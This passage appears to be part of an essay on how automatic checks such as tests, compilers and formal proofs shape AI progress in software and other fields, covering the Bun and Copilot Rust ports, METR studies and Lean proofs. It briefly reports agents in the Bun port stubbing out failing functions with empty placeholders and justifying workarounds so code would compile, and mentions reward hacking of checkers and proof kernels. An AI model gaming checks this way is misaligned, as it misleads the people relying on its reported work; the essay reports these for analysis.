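Formal verification is a stricter check. It requires a program, a formal specification that states in logic what the program must do, and a proof, checked by a machine, that the program meets the specification on every permitted input. A specification for the second largest distinct number in a list `xs` could have these parts:

- Before the program runs, `xs` contains at least two different numbers.
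- Afterwards, the result *r* is in `xs`.
- `xs` also contains a number *m* that is larger than *r*.
- Every number in `xs` either equals *m* or is no larger than *r*.

For [5, 5, 3], the result 3 meets these conditions with *m* = 5, but the result 5 doesn't, because nothing in the list is larger.

Suppose a program reads the list from left to right and stores the two largest distinct numbers so far. To prove it correct, the programmer states a loop invariant, a condition that stays true throughout the loop. Here the invariant is that the stored numbers are the two largest distinct numbers among the items already read, or just one number if those items are all equal. The prover checks that the invariant holds at the start, that reading one more item keeps it true, and that it implies the specification once the program has read the whole list. These three checks cover lists of every length,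 which no finite set of tests could do.

Dafny is a programming language designed for formal verification. The programmer supplies the specification and the invariants, and an automatic prover fills in most of the proof. A program may still be correct if the prover fails, since Rice's theorem rules out a method that can decide for every program whether it meets its specification.

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that searches a sorted list and returns the position of a value, or −1 if the value is absent. A weak specification might require only that the result be at least −1 and less than the length of the list. A program that always returns −1 meets this condition, so a prover would certify it even though it never finds anything.

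Zeng and colleagues therefore ask for two proofs, one that the program satisfies the specification and one that any result satisfying the specification equals the program's result. Suppose the specification for the larger of two numbers *a* and *b* says only that the result is at least *a*. For 3 and 7, it permits a result of 5, while the program returns 7, so the second proof fails and shows that the specification is incomplete. This test may be too strict where a user would accept several answers. For example, someone searching a list for a value that occurs twice might accept either position, but a specification that allows both would fail.

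The second proof makes the task far harder. Claude 4 Sonnet, a model from 2025, solved 75.81% of an older, simpler set of problems but none of those in *VeriEquivBench*, even with four attempts at each. While building the benchmark, Zeng and colleagues also used Claude models to write Dafny programs with weaker, incomplete specifications. Given a Python solution and several rounds of correction, the models produced programs that the prover accepted for 75.8% of the original problems. A success rate for verified code therefore means little without some measure of how complete the specifications are. Current models are much stronger than Claude 4 Sonnet, so its score of zero is little evidence of how they would perform.

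### Specifications that miss the point

Even experts write faulty specifications. Zeng and colleagues cite an analysis that found errors in 10% of the expert-written specifications in one well-known Dafny collection, and their own review found errors or ambiguities in another 18%. These specifications were meant to be the standard for judging whether a model's work was correct.

Proofs in both directions can't show that the specification is what the user wanted. For example, `sorted(xs)[-2]` can match a specification for the second-largest value that counts duplicates when the user wanted to ignore them. Zeng and colleagues add a final step in which a model translates the specification back into English for the user to confirm. The proof shows that the code matches the specification, but the user still has to read the description and notice if it isn't what they wanted.

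Other qualities seldom appear in a specification. The expression `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` and a tangled 200-line program could meet the same conditions on every valid list and pass every test, but only the first is easy to change later. A maintainer may also want new code to follow the project's naming habits or reuse its existing functions. Style checkers can enforce some of these preferences, but METR's maintainers rejected patches for reasons that the tests didn't measure.

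Many requests also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down for the agent. The Qwen Team found training tasks whose instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions on Slack. To see how often coding agents misunderstand people, the team had a model label more than 500,000 exchanges between a coding assistant and senior engineers at the company. After the opening request, 20.0% of the engineers' messages expressed disapproval. Faulty execution accounted for 56.6% of the reasons, and better tests might catch many of those faults. Misunderstandings accounted for another 21.1%, and tests would help less with these unless they were written by someone who knew what the engineer meant.

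Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, tested whether it helps to write down what code is meant to do. They built three small projects in which the code didn't show an important requirement. In one, a program decided access by using the first matching rule in a list, but the intended policy was that higher-priority rules should win and that a refusal should override a permission of equal priority. A small model had to add a function that followed this policy. It failed all three attempts on each project when given only the code, but succeeded every time when given a description that stated the requirement.

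Descriptions that only restated readable code made no difference, because the model could already do those tasks without them. Stating the intent took the model from complete failure to complete success on the three projects. Arman and Molybog designed those projects so that nobody could infer the rule from the code, so the result doesn't show how often agents need stated intent.

They then tested whether documentation helped an agent handle real bug reports from ten projects, using models from two families. When the agent could read the source code, adding documentation gave no improvement over the bug report alone. However, a model had written this documentation from the code itself. A faithful description of the code can make a file easier to understand, but it can't add information about intended behavior that is missing from the code.

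## Observations of AI in software work

If automatic checks explain much of AI's success at programming, AI should do best in the software work where those checks are strongest. Porting a program to another language is close to the ideal case, because the old program already specifies what the new one should do. Two very large ports in 2026 tested this, although both come from companies that sell coding agents.

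### Two large ports

Bun runs JavaScript and TypeScript programs outside a web browser. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents running an early version of Claude Fable 5 moved Bun to Rust from Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Stephen Toub led GitHub's port of the software that runs its Copilot agent.

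| | Bun | GitHub's Copilot runtime |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | Zig to Rust | TypeScript to Rust |
| Size | 535,496 lines of Zig | More than 800,000 lines of Rust |
| Time | 11 days | About 14.5 weeks |
| Cost of the AI | About $165,000 | About $120,000 |
| Method | Everything at once | Piece by piece |

The Bun port went through these stages:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a written guide, and agents then added a list of how long each piece of data should stay in memory.
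2. Agents translated all 1,448 Zig files. For each file, two other agents compared the Rust with the original. Sumner had forbidden the agents to run the compiler, and none of the new code worked yet.
3. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which 64 agents divided among themselves and fixed.
4. Agents got basic commands to run without crashing.
5. Agents ran Bun's test files in batches and repaired the failures, at first on one machine and then on servers covering six platforms. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days. Sumner merged the port when every test passed on every platform.

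The tests had no part in the first draft. The agents later used them to find where the new program still behaved differently from the old one, and the results determined when the port was ready to merge. The same tests worked on both versions because Sumner's team had written them in TypeScript, a language that Bun runs. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner confirmed that the agents hadn't skipped or deleted any tests. Willison (2026) also credits this test suite with making so much automation possible.

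But the agents also had the old source code, where they could find nearly everything they needed to know about what to write. In the terms of Liang's model, very few of their decisions were novel. We can't tell from the port how much of its success came from the tests and how much from having a complete example to translate. Researchers could test this by giving some agents only the old code and others only the tests.

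Rust's type system was the third thing that helped, and the reason for the port. Many of Bun's bugs came from using memory after freeing it, freeing it twice or forgetting to free it. Sumner could have written a style guide against these mistakes, but somebody would have had to enforce it. Rust's compiler rejects most code that uses freed memory, and Rust frees memory automatically when the program no longer needs it. These strict formal rules helped check the code, whether or not they also made it easier to predict. The protection is incomplete because about 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler relaxes some of its checks.

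The agents could also easily pass the compiler's checks without fixing the errors. When Sumner asked them to make every part of the program compile, they replaced some functions that had errors with empty placeholders and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. Sumner told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

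GitHub moved its Copilot runtime to Rust in stages. *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) reports that agents wrote most of the code and Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but no person read all of it. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) counts 128 pull requests, averaging more than 6,000 lines each, and lists automated testing and human review among the methods. The team used an interface that let the old code call Rust code, so it could keep releasing new versions throughout. Each new piece therefore had to work inside a product that people were already using, which can expose faults that no test covers, though only after the new code is in use.

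*Making the migration affordable* (Downie, 2026) quotes Toub's estimate that the port would once have taken a whole team a year or two. For Bun, Sumner estimates three engineers for about a year. Nobody can check either figure, but Sumner and Toub (2026, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*) agree that their companies wouldn't have attempted the work without agents.

These cases show that such ports can succeed, but not how often they do. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) also lists rewrites at Shopify, X and Discord, some unfinished. Companies have more reason to publicise a successful rewrite than an abandoned one.

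### What Bun's tests missed

By the time of Sumner's account, users and developers had found 19 regressions, meaning things that worked in the old version and broke in the new one. The team has fixed all of them. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently.

In one case, the Zig program used `assert` to check the result of a function call, and the agents translated it as `debug_assert!`, which looks equivalent. Zig runs the call in every version of the program, but the Rust compiler removes the whole check, including the call, from the version that goes to users. The call added a file to a list used for updating web pages during development, so the feature sometimes failed for users but worked in the developers' own version.

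Another regression came from a placeholder. The old program stored long file names in blocks of 2,048, and the agents set the block size to 64 until they could supply the proper value. This cut the number of names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the new limit, but evidently no test did.

The suite also wrongly failed the Rust version of Bun on one test, which gave it a configuration file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The Rust version used memory more efficiently than the old program and could read the file, so it returned no error.

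Reviewing agents caught some faults in code that had compiled cleanly. In one case, the program asked a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used the freed memory and then freed it again. The reviewer saw only the proposed change, not the reasoning behind it, and was told to assume the code was wrong. Reading and testing evidently caught partly different faults, as Jain found when combining the two to choose among repairs.

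Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, objected to the idea that tests made a million lines of unreviewed code safe. According to 机器之心's *仅11天，Claude重写百万行代码，AI史诗级工程却引来愤怒* (2026), a Chinese news report, he asked why such complete tests hadn't caught the bugs in the old version. He blames those bugs on poor engineering habits. His question is a good one because the old program passed the suite despite its memory bugs, so the port could pass with equally serious faults. The tests mainly established that the two versions behaved alike in the cases somebody had thought to include, and any improvement had to come from something other than the tests.

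Bun does seem to have improved. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that are gone from the Rust version, though the Rust version also includes work done after the port. In one trial, each version built the same small project 2,000 times. The Zig version's memory use climbed to 6,745 megabytes, while the Rust version's levelled off at 609. Anthropic's Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June.

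But passing the tests didn't make Bun ready for general release. In *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Lockwood (2026) noted on 27 July that 11 weeks had passed since the last official version, the longest gap since 2022. Over 18 days, the number of open pull requests from the project's bot had risen from 1,277 to 2,475. Lockwood treats these as signs that the rewrite wasn't really finished. Sumner had already distinguished merging the port from releasing it, and the count doesn't show how many of the requests repaired faults in the port, but its growth suggests that agents were proposing changes much faster than the project was deciding on them.

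Some requirements of a port are also easy to leave out of a test suite. When Downie moved a blogging program to a newer framework by hand, old web addresses and users' existing passwords had to keep working. An agent that has only the program's code may have no information about the thousands of other websites that link to the old addresses.

### Uneven success within technical work

OpenAI's internal data cover a wider range of work and fit the argument from automatic checks less well. The estimated success rates are 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that serves models. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the lower rate as agents stumbling on core software engineering. That description is too broad, because serving code is a speciality with unusually strict demands on speed.

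Engineers can check serving code by comparing its output with that of a slower, trusted program and by timing it. It is harder to test how well an agent has monitored a training run, because someone has to decide which odd readings mattered. If the availability of tests determined success, we would expect agents to do better at writing serving code than at monitoring training runs, which is the opposite of what has been observed.

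There are several possible reasons for the gap. Serving code has to be correct, fast and stable under heavy use all at once, and realistic tests may require many expensive machines, so they may be too slow or expensive for an agent to repeat. Monitoring may also be easy to get right by default. If nine training runs in ten are healthy, an agent that always reports that nothing is wrong will be right 90% of the time, so the two rates may not measure equally demanding work.

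Length explains some of the variation in OpenAI's data, but probably not this much. EconoTimes gives the company's estimates for tasks of two different lengths:

| Time a person would need | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In both months, moving to the longer tasks lowered the rate by 10 or 11 percentage points. Task length could explain all of the 54-point gap between monitoring and serving code only if serving tasks were far longer than monitoring tasks. The human times are also estimates. OpenAI's researchers choose what to hand over, so the rates apply to work they thought worth delegating. If they delegate only the more routine monitoring work but try the agents on difficult serving code because it would save more time, the gap would overstate how much better the agents are at monitoring code.

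Microsoft has published a record of merged pull requests, a stricter measure of success than passing tests alone because a maintainer must also approve each merge. From May 2025, Microsoft developers gave work to GitHub's coding agent in dotnet/runtime, a project of millions of lines of code that programs for the company's .NET platform run on. Over ten months the agent opened 878 pull requests, and the project merged 535 of them.

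A summary on daily.dev puts the overall success rate at 67.9%, presumably excluding requests that were still open. The rate was 84.7% for cleaning up and removing code, and 54.5% for improving performance. Cleanup resembles porting code in that the program should behave exactly as before, which existing tests can check. Cleanup also requires few decisions, so either its simplicity or the ability to check the results could explain its high success rate.

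The result for performance is harder to reconcile with the argument from checks, because running time is a continuous reward of the kind on Jason Wei's list and a machine can measure it. But a change can speed up one case and slow down another, and a maintainer has to decide whether a small gain justifies more complicated code. Easy speedups are also scarce in a project that experts have been optimising for years, so being able to measure running time helps less there.

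Context seems to have mattered at least as much as the kind of task. The agent's success rate rose from 41.7% to about 71% after the team wrote proper setup instructions. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and some of the rise may have come from better models or from developers learning what to delegate. The instructions may also have helped partly by letting the agent check its work, since an agent that doesn't know how to build a project can't run its tests.

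Tests made up 65.7% of the lines the agent added. According to the summary, such tests may make incorrect behaviour the expected result, the agent struggled with architectural judgement, and reviewing code had replaced writing it as the main bottleneck.

### Trials with developers

Unlike company records, randomised trials can show how long the same work would have taken without AI, because researchers randomly choose which tasks a developer may use AI for.

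METR ran the best-known trial in early 2025. It recruited 16 experienced developers of large open-source projects, who supplied 246 real tasks from those projects. METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task, and the developers recorded how long they took. When AI was allowed, most used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%.

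These models are now far out of date, so the result is weak evidence about present tools, but it is still informative about causes. The projects were mature software whose code could be compiled and run, and the models were already good at short programming problems with tests. METR's suggested explanations were mostly about context. The developers knew their projects very well, the projects were large, and much of what made a change acceptable was not written down. The developers also rejected or reworked much of what the models wrote, which took time.

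METR began a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. This time AI appeared to save time:

| Developers | Estimated change in time with AI | Range compatible with the data |
|---|---|---|
| Those from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both ranges include no effect. METR still thinks it likely that AI was saving developers more time than in early 2025, and that these figures understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they held back some tasks for the same reason. If those were the tasks where AI helps most, leaving them out lowers the estimate. METR also paid less than before, which may have changed who volunteered. Some developers ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how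 long each task took.

METR concluded that the data were only weak evidence of the size of the speedup and began redesigning the experiment. The trial began more than a year before the current models were released, so the effect could now be much larger.

Both trials measured how fast a person works with AI, not whether an agent can finish a task alone. An agent might complete half its tasks perfectly and still save no time if the developer has to read everything to find out which half. Good tests should reduce that reading, so AI should save more time in well-tested parts of a project. Neither trial was designed to measure this. Researchers could do so by rating how well existing tests cover each task before assigning it, and by separately recording how long the developer spends explaining the task, waiting for the agent and reviewing its work.

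## Comparisons of software with other fields

Within software, the tasks that are easiest to check are often also the simplest or the best documented, so it is hard to isolate the effect of checking. Comparing whole fields is another way to test for that effect. If verifier's law is right, models should improve faster wherever a machine can check the answers, whether or not the work involves programming.

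Comparing software with other fields requires a common unit. Fixing 80% of a set of bugs may be harder or easier than answering 80% of a set of chemistry questions. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring the difficulty of every task by how long it takes a person.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Before its November 2026 update, METR used 228 tasks, which ranged from looking up a fact to training a classifier. The procedure has three steps:

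1. Software engineers attempt each task against the clock, typically about four per task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
2. Each model attempts every task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. People then review attempts that look like reward hacking.
3. METR fits a curve for each model that predicts its chance of success from the human time.

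The curve has this form, where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

A higher α means a more capable model, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is one half, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2 to the power α/β. METR found an average β of roughly 0.6, which means that doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. For a model with a time horizon of two hours, the curve then predicts:

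| Human time | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 86% |
| 24 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 65% |
| 2 hours | 50% |
| 4 hours | 35% |
| 8 hours | 23% |

Someone who needs the model to succeed four times in five can therefore rely on it only for tasks of about 24 minutes.

The curve describes averages, and results on single tasks can be far from it. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works on them. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people. The people METR times are new to each task, so someone who knows the project might need less time.

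### How reliable the estimates are

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models. METR had no usable human times for 29% of the tasks, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate instead.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons were much less certain. If all the human times were wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This would multiply every model's horizon by the same amount, so the doubling time would not change. But if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short,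 which could change the doubling time.

Nguyen and Fithian also question METR's assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. When they let the data determine the shape of the curve, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted held-out results better than METR's did. They don't dispute the exponential growth.

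*How to game the METR plot* argues that the steady growth in METR's time horizons comes almost automatically from the shape of the curve and developers' efforts to improve on the kind of task METR measures. The first half of this argument seems too strong. METR fits the curves without using the models' release dates, so the formula can't make horizons grow over time unless newer models solve more tasks. The second half is harder to dismiss, because it would explain the growth by what companies choose to train for.

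Another difficulty is that the tasks became too easy for the best models. Understanding AI, a newsletter, notes that METR can find a model's limit only if the model fails some tasks, and that Claude Opus 4.6 could already solve some of the hardest. By May 2026, METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

### Nine benchmarks in 2025

METR's first comparison of fields, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025), estimated how long people needed for the tasks in nine existing benchmarks and calculated models' time horizons from published scores. Where only an overall score existed, it assumed a β of 0.6 and found the horizon that would produce that score. This method can be far off when a model is much better or worse than the benchmark's typical task requires.

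Software was not unusual among the fields compared. Horizons for software tasks, competition programming, mathematics contests and graduate-level science questions ranged from 50 to over 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. The horizon for one set of mathematics contest problems doubled about every three months, faster than the horizon for METR's own software tasks, which doubled about every four.

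Language models have also improved at mathematics contests and science questions, which are mostly written in ordinary language. This is further evidence against formal syntax as the main cause of their skill at software. Automatic checking is a much better explanation, because a machine can mark both kinds of question with an answer key. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model's score on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond rose from 38.8% at the benchmark's release to more than 90% two years later. Experts with doctorates score 65% to 74%.

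On tasks that required an agent to use ordinary programs or websites, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and mathematics, or around two minutes. Yet this work is entirely digital, and a program can usually check the results. Inaccurate mouse clicks account for some of the gap, since they were involved in 75% of the failures on OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks. But the horizon was also short on the other, WebArena, which gave agents the underlying text of each web page. Computer use was about two years behind software but improving about as fast. The result is therefore evidence against digital access and automatic checking as explanations of how good models are at a given moment, but not as explanations of how fast they improve.

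Driving was the slowest field. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, or grew roughly 50% a year, whereas a horizon that doubles every four months grows about eightfold a year. The slower growth is consistent with the idea that fast, repeatable checks matter, because a test drive takes real time and a crash cannot be undone. It is also consistent with physical work simply being harder. The comparison includes only one physical field, so it cannot separate the two explanations.

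Time isn't a good measure of difficulty in every field. Models answered well over half of the questions about hour-long videos, but a video's length had little to do with how hard the questions were, so METR left the video benchmarks out of its main analysis.

For this question, the comparison's largest weakness is its choice of fields. METR's staff acknowledge that almost any benchmark task costs little to run and score, which makes it a good target for reinforcement learning. They also note that people may build benchmarks mainly where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, hardly appear. A comparison among checkable fields can't show that they advance faster than other fields, though it can show that software isn't special among them.

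### Tasks that depend on judgment

METR's update of 20 November 2026 partly filled this gap. Kinniment and colleagues, who were interested in skills that could speed up AI research, added open-ended tasks to the ones a program can score. Newsroom America, drawing on *MIT Technology Review*, reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but that models were still worse at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

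In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar" on this task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America doesn't define the bar, and a design could clear it and still not be worth running, so it is unclear how close the newest models are to designing an evaluation that METR would use.

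In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This may be the collection of rated conceptual arguments on which METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If so, the task does have a check, because once people have rated the arguments, a computer can instantly compare a model's scores with theirs, as it can mark a mathematics contest. However, the ratings are opinions, and where raters disagree, a model that learns from them gets a noisy signal. Of Jason Wei's five properties, the task would have speed and scale but fall short on agreement and low noise.

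METR had found a similar contrast in earlier tests. In June, METR (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tried could solve. On a more open-ended research task, the same model chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. By September, METR (2026) considered Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, on verifiable tasks. METR based that judgment mainly on one exercise in training a small language model quickly on a limited budget, and on what Anthropic told it.

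These comparisons are more informative than those between software and driving because all the tasks belong to AI research. An agent can do all of them on a computer, and AI companies badly want to automate the whole field, so a lack of access or commercial interest doesn't easily explain the gap. A shortage of examples might explain it, since models can learn from millions of public programs but from far fewer well-designed evaluations of AI systems, and even fewer that include a record of how the designer arrived at them.

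Different grading standards may also explain part of the gap between software and evaluation design. A program passes if its output is right, while METR's researchers asked whether an evaluation was useful to them, which is a harder standard. Software scores also fall when people judge the work, as the maintainers' reviews of patches showed, so the gap would probably be smaller if researchers had judged the software tasks by whether they would use the result.

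Models still improved at evaluation design, a task with no automatic test. Going from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is real progress, but nobody can convert those phrases into a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. The prediction about rates of progress is therefore largely untested, because progress is hardest to measure in the fields where it is predicted to be slow.

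### Twenty-two fields ranked by how they check answers

Tan and colleagues took another approach and counted self-improvement loops. In such a loop, an AI system attempts tasks, uses its failures to change its training data, its tools and instructions, or its parameters, and keeps the changes that improve its score. The researchers found 55 working loops in 22 fields and placed each field on a ladder:

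| Rung | How the field checks an answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | Running tests or comparing with an exact answer |
| 2 | Simulation |
| 3 | Reproducing a reported result |
| 4 | Carrying out a procedure with a physical instrument |
| 5 | An expert with a rubric and no established right answer |

All but two of the loops were on the first three rungs. The exceptions were one in robotic manipulation, on rung 4, and one for classifying criminal charges, a narrow legal task in a field on rung 5. The number of loops rose from 22 to 55 in August 2026, and none of the new ones was above rung 2. Eight fields still had no loops afterward.

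The correlation between a field's rung and its number of loops was −0.75, so fields with harder checks had fewer loops. One alternative explanation is that models are worse at those fields, which would also discourage people from building loops. To test this, Tan and colleagues measured capability by models' scores on exam-style questions and calculated partial correlations, which remove the part of a relationship that a third quantity can account for. The correlation between rung and loops was still −0.67 after controlling for capability. The correlation between capability and loops fell from 0.64 to 0.45 after controlling for rung and was no longer statistically significant.

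This second analysis covers only 17 fields because the other five had no suitable capability score. By a standard approximation, the results are compatible with a true correlation from about −0.26 to −0.87 for the rung and from about −0.06 to 0.77 for capability. The rung therefore probably matters, but the data are not enough to conclude that it matters more than capability.

Tan and colleagues assigned the rungs themselves. They based each one on how the field's main benchmark of practical work checks its answers, which makes the result partly circular. Most loops need a score to decide which changes to keep, and builders naturally use the benchmark that exists. Where a benchmark runs on automatic tests, an automatic loop is easy to set up; where it needs a panel of experts, almost nobody will set one up. The correlation confirms that people build automatic loops where automatic scores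 are available, and there are many loops in fields that attract many AI researchers. It doesn't show that models improve faster in those fields. (The system that Tan and colleagues propose for improvement in every field has itself been through tests only on code and closed-form science.)

Their most useful finding may be about five fields on rung 5: economics, clinical decision support, law, history and philosophy. Models scored between 67.8 and 80.8 on examination-style questions there, about as well as in fields where loops already work. Robotic manipulation has a loop despite a capability score of only 12.8. Models can evidently answer many questions about law and history, but the five fields lack an easy way to tell whether a piece of practical work is good.

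In six pairs of benchmarks, models scored 35 to 83 points lower on practical work than on questions with fixed answers. Some of this gap exists because the practical work is harder. Five of the six pairs also compare the best published scores of different systems, some of them old. The gap was widest in the humanities, where the practical score came from o3-mini, a model several generations out of date.

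### Persuasion

Persuasion is the clearest counterexample to the prediction. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

No compiler or test suite can check whether an argument will persuade someone. That depends on the listener, so it can only be tested on people. A donation is an objective outcome, but each trial takes several minutes of someone's attention, the result varies from person to person, and nobody can reset a listener to try a second version. Models became very good at persuasion even though it does poorly on speed, scale and noise, the properties on Wei's list where code does best or can be made to do well with better tests.

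A defender of the law could reply that persuasion has a lot of training data, since people have been arguing in public and in writing for centuries. The defender could add that companies have long trained chatbots on human preferences between answers, and that the answers people prefer may have much in common with the ones that convince them. Human approval would then be a rough verifier for persuasion, available in large quantities though not automatic. This explanation is plausible, but it weakens the law considerably, because nearly every kind of writing has readers who can express a preference.

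The comparison with people also measures something different from a time horizon. A model can beat the best human debaters because it is improving quickly, or because people were never very good at changing each other's minds. A result from one date can't show which explanation is right, so it doesn't test verifier's law, which is about how easily a skill improves with training. The study does rule out the stronger claim, common in popular accounts of coding agents, that models reach expert level only where their work can be checked automatically.

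### Investment, access and data

The effect of automatic checking is hard to separate from the other explanations because these factors tend to occur together. Software has automatic tests, abundant public data, paying customers and no physical component. Driving has paying customers and plenty of recorded data, but it is physical and slow to test. No field compared here lacks automatic tests while sharing all of software's other advantages.

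Neither investment nor digital access alone can explain the differences between fields, though each may be necessary. Tesla has spent many years and a great deal of money on self-driving software, yet its progress was the slowest METR measured. Computer use lagged far behind programming in 2025, although both are digital. Companies also tend to invest where progress is visible. Once a widely watched chart measures software tasks, a company has a reason to train for similar tasks, and the next model's score then looks like further evidence that software is naturally suited to AI.

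The choice of measure matters as much as any of these. Naam compared horizons at an 80% success rate, extrapolated from benchmarks, with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own internal work. For the same models, the benchmark figures were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation adds error, and some internal tasks may have been impossible, but attributing a factor of 30 or 40 to these problems alone would require good evidence. That factor is nearly as large as the gap between programming and computer use in METR's 2025 comparison. Comparing benchmark scores in one field with everyday work in another could therefore make models look dozens of times better at the first even if they were equally good at both.

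## Attempts to extend the method to other fields

Software already had compilers and tests, but researchers in fields without them can try to build an equivalent. Mathematicians have a formal language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Elsewhere, researchers write programs that score attempted solutions, use language models as judges, or train models on code and mathematics in the hope that the skill carries over.

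### A formal language for mathematics

Mathematicians usually write proofs in a mixture of formulas and ordinary language, and other mathematicians check them by reading. Lean replaces the ordinary language with code. The home page of Lean gives this definition of a prime number:

`def IsPrime (n : Nat) := 1 < n ∧ ∀ k, 1 < k → k < n → ¬ k ∣ n`

In the proof language Lean, mathematical definitions are written as code. For example, *n* is defined as prime if it is greater than 1 and no number between 1 and *n* divides it. A theorem is a statement built from such definitions, and its proof is more code. A small program called the kernel checks that each step of the proof follows from Lean's axioms, its definitions or something already proved. Unlike an answer key, which covers only solved problems, the kernel can also check proofs of open problems. A model can therefore attempt an open problem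 thousands of times and have each attempt reliably checked.

The most famous result of this approach is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's model Claude and released on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero. Knowing this helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that instead of a conventional paper, Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people had ever written in the language.

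The next day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof on four grounds:

1. The formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file of raw proof steps.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's library with the vetted version.
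4. Every step is valid. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the file.

Experts had already done the work for the first check. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) reported a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library, more than a year before anyone had a proof. Because other people had written this specification in advance, neither Alpöge nor Claude could adjust it to suit the proof.

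The fourth check deals with the risk that the kernel itself has a bug. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that AI agents had become very good at finding such bugs, including in Lean's official kernel. The Lean team responded with con-leche, a kernel that comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. When its creator wrote *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), he had not yet seen an agent exploit a kernel bug without being told to, so this kind of reward hacking was still theoretical.

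Automatic checking also made it safe to rewrite the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version about 220 times shorter, at 76,000 lines. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* reports that six kernels accepted it and that its theorems are identical to the originals. Nobody had to read the old version to confirm this, just as Bun's test suite could compare two programs without anyone reading either in full.

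### What the kernel leaves open

As with proofs about programs, someone has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a plausible but wrong version of Fermat's Last Theorem, in which *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. This version is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

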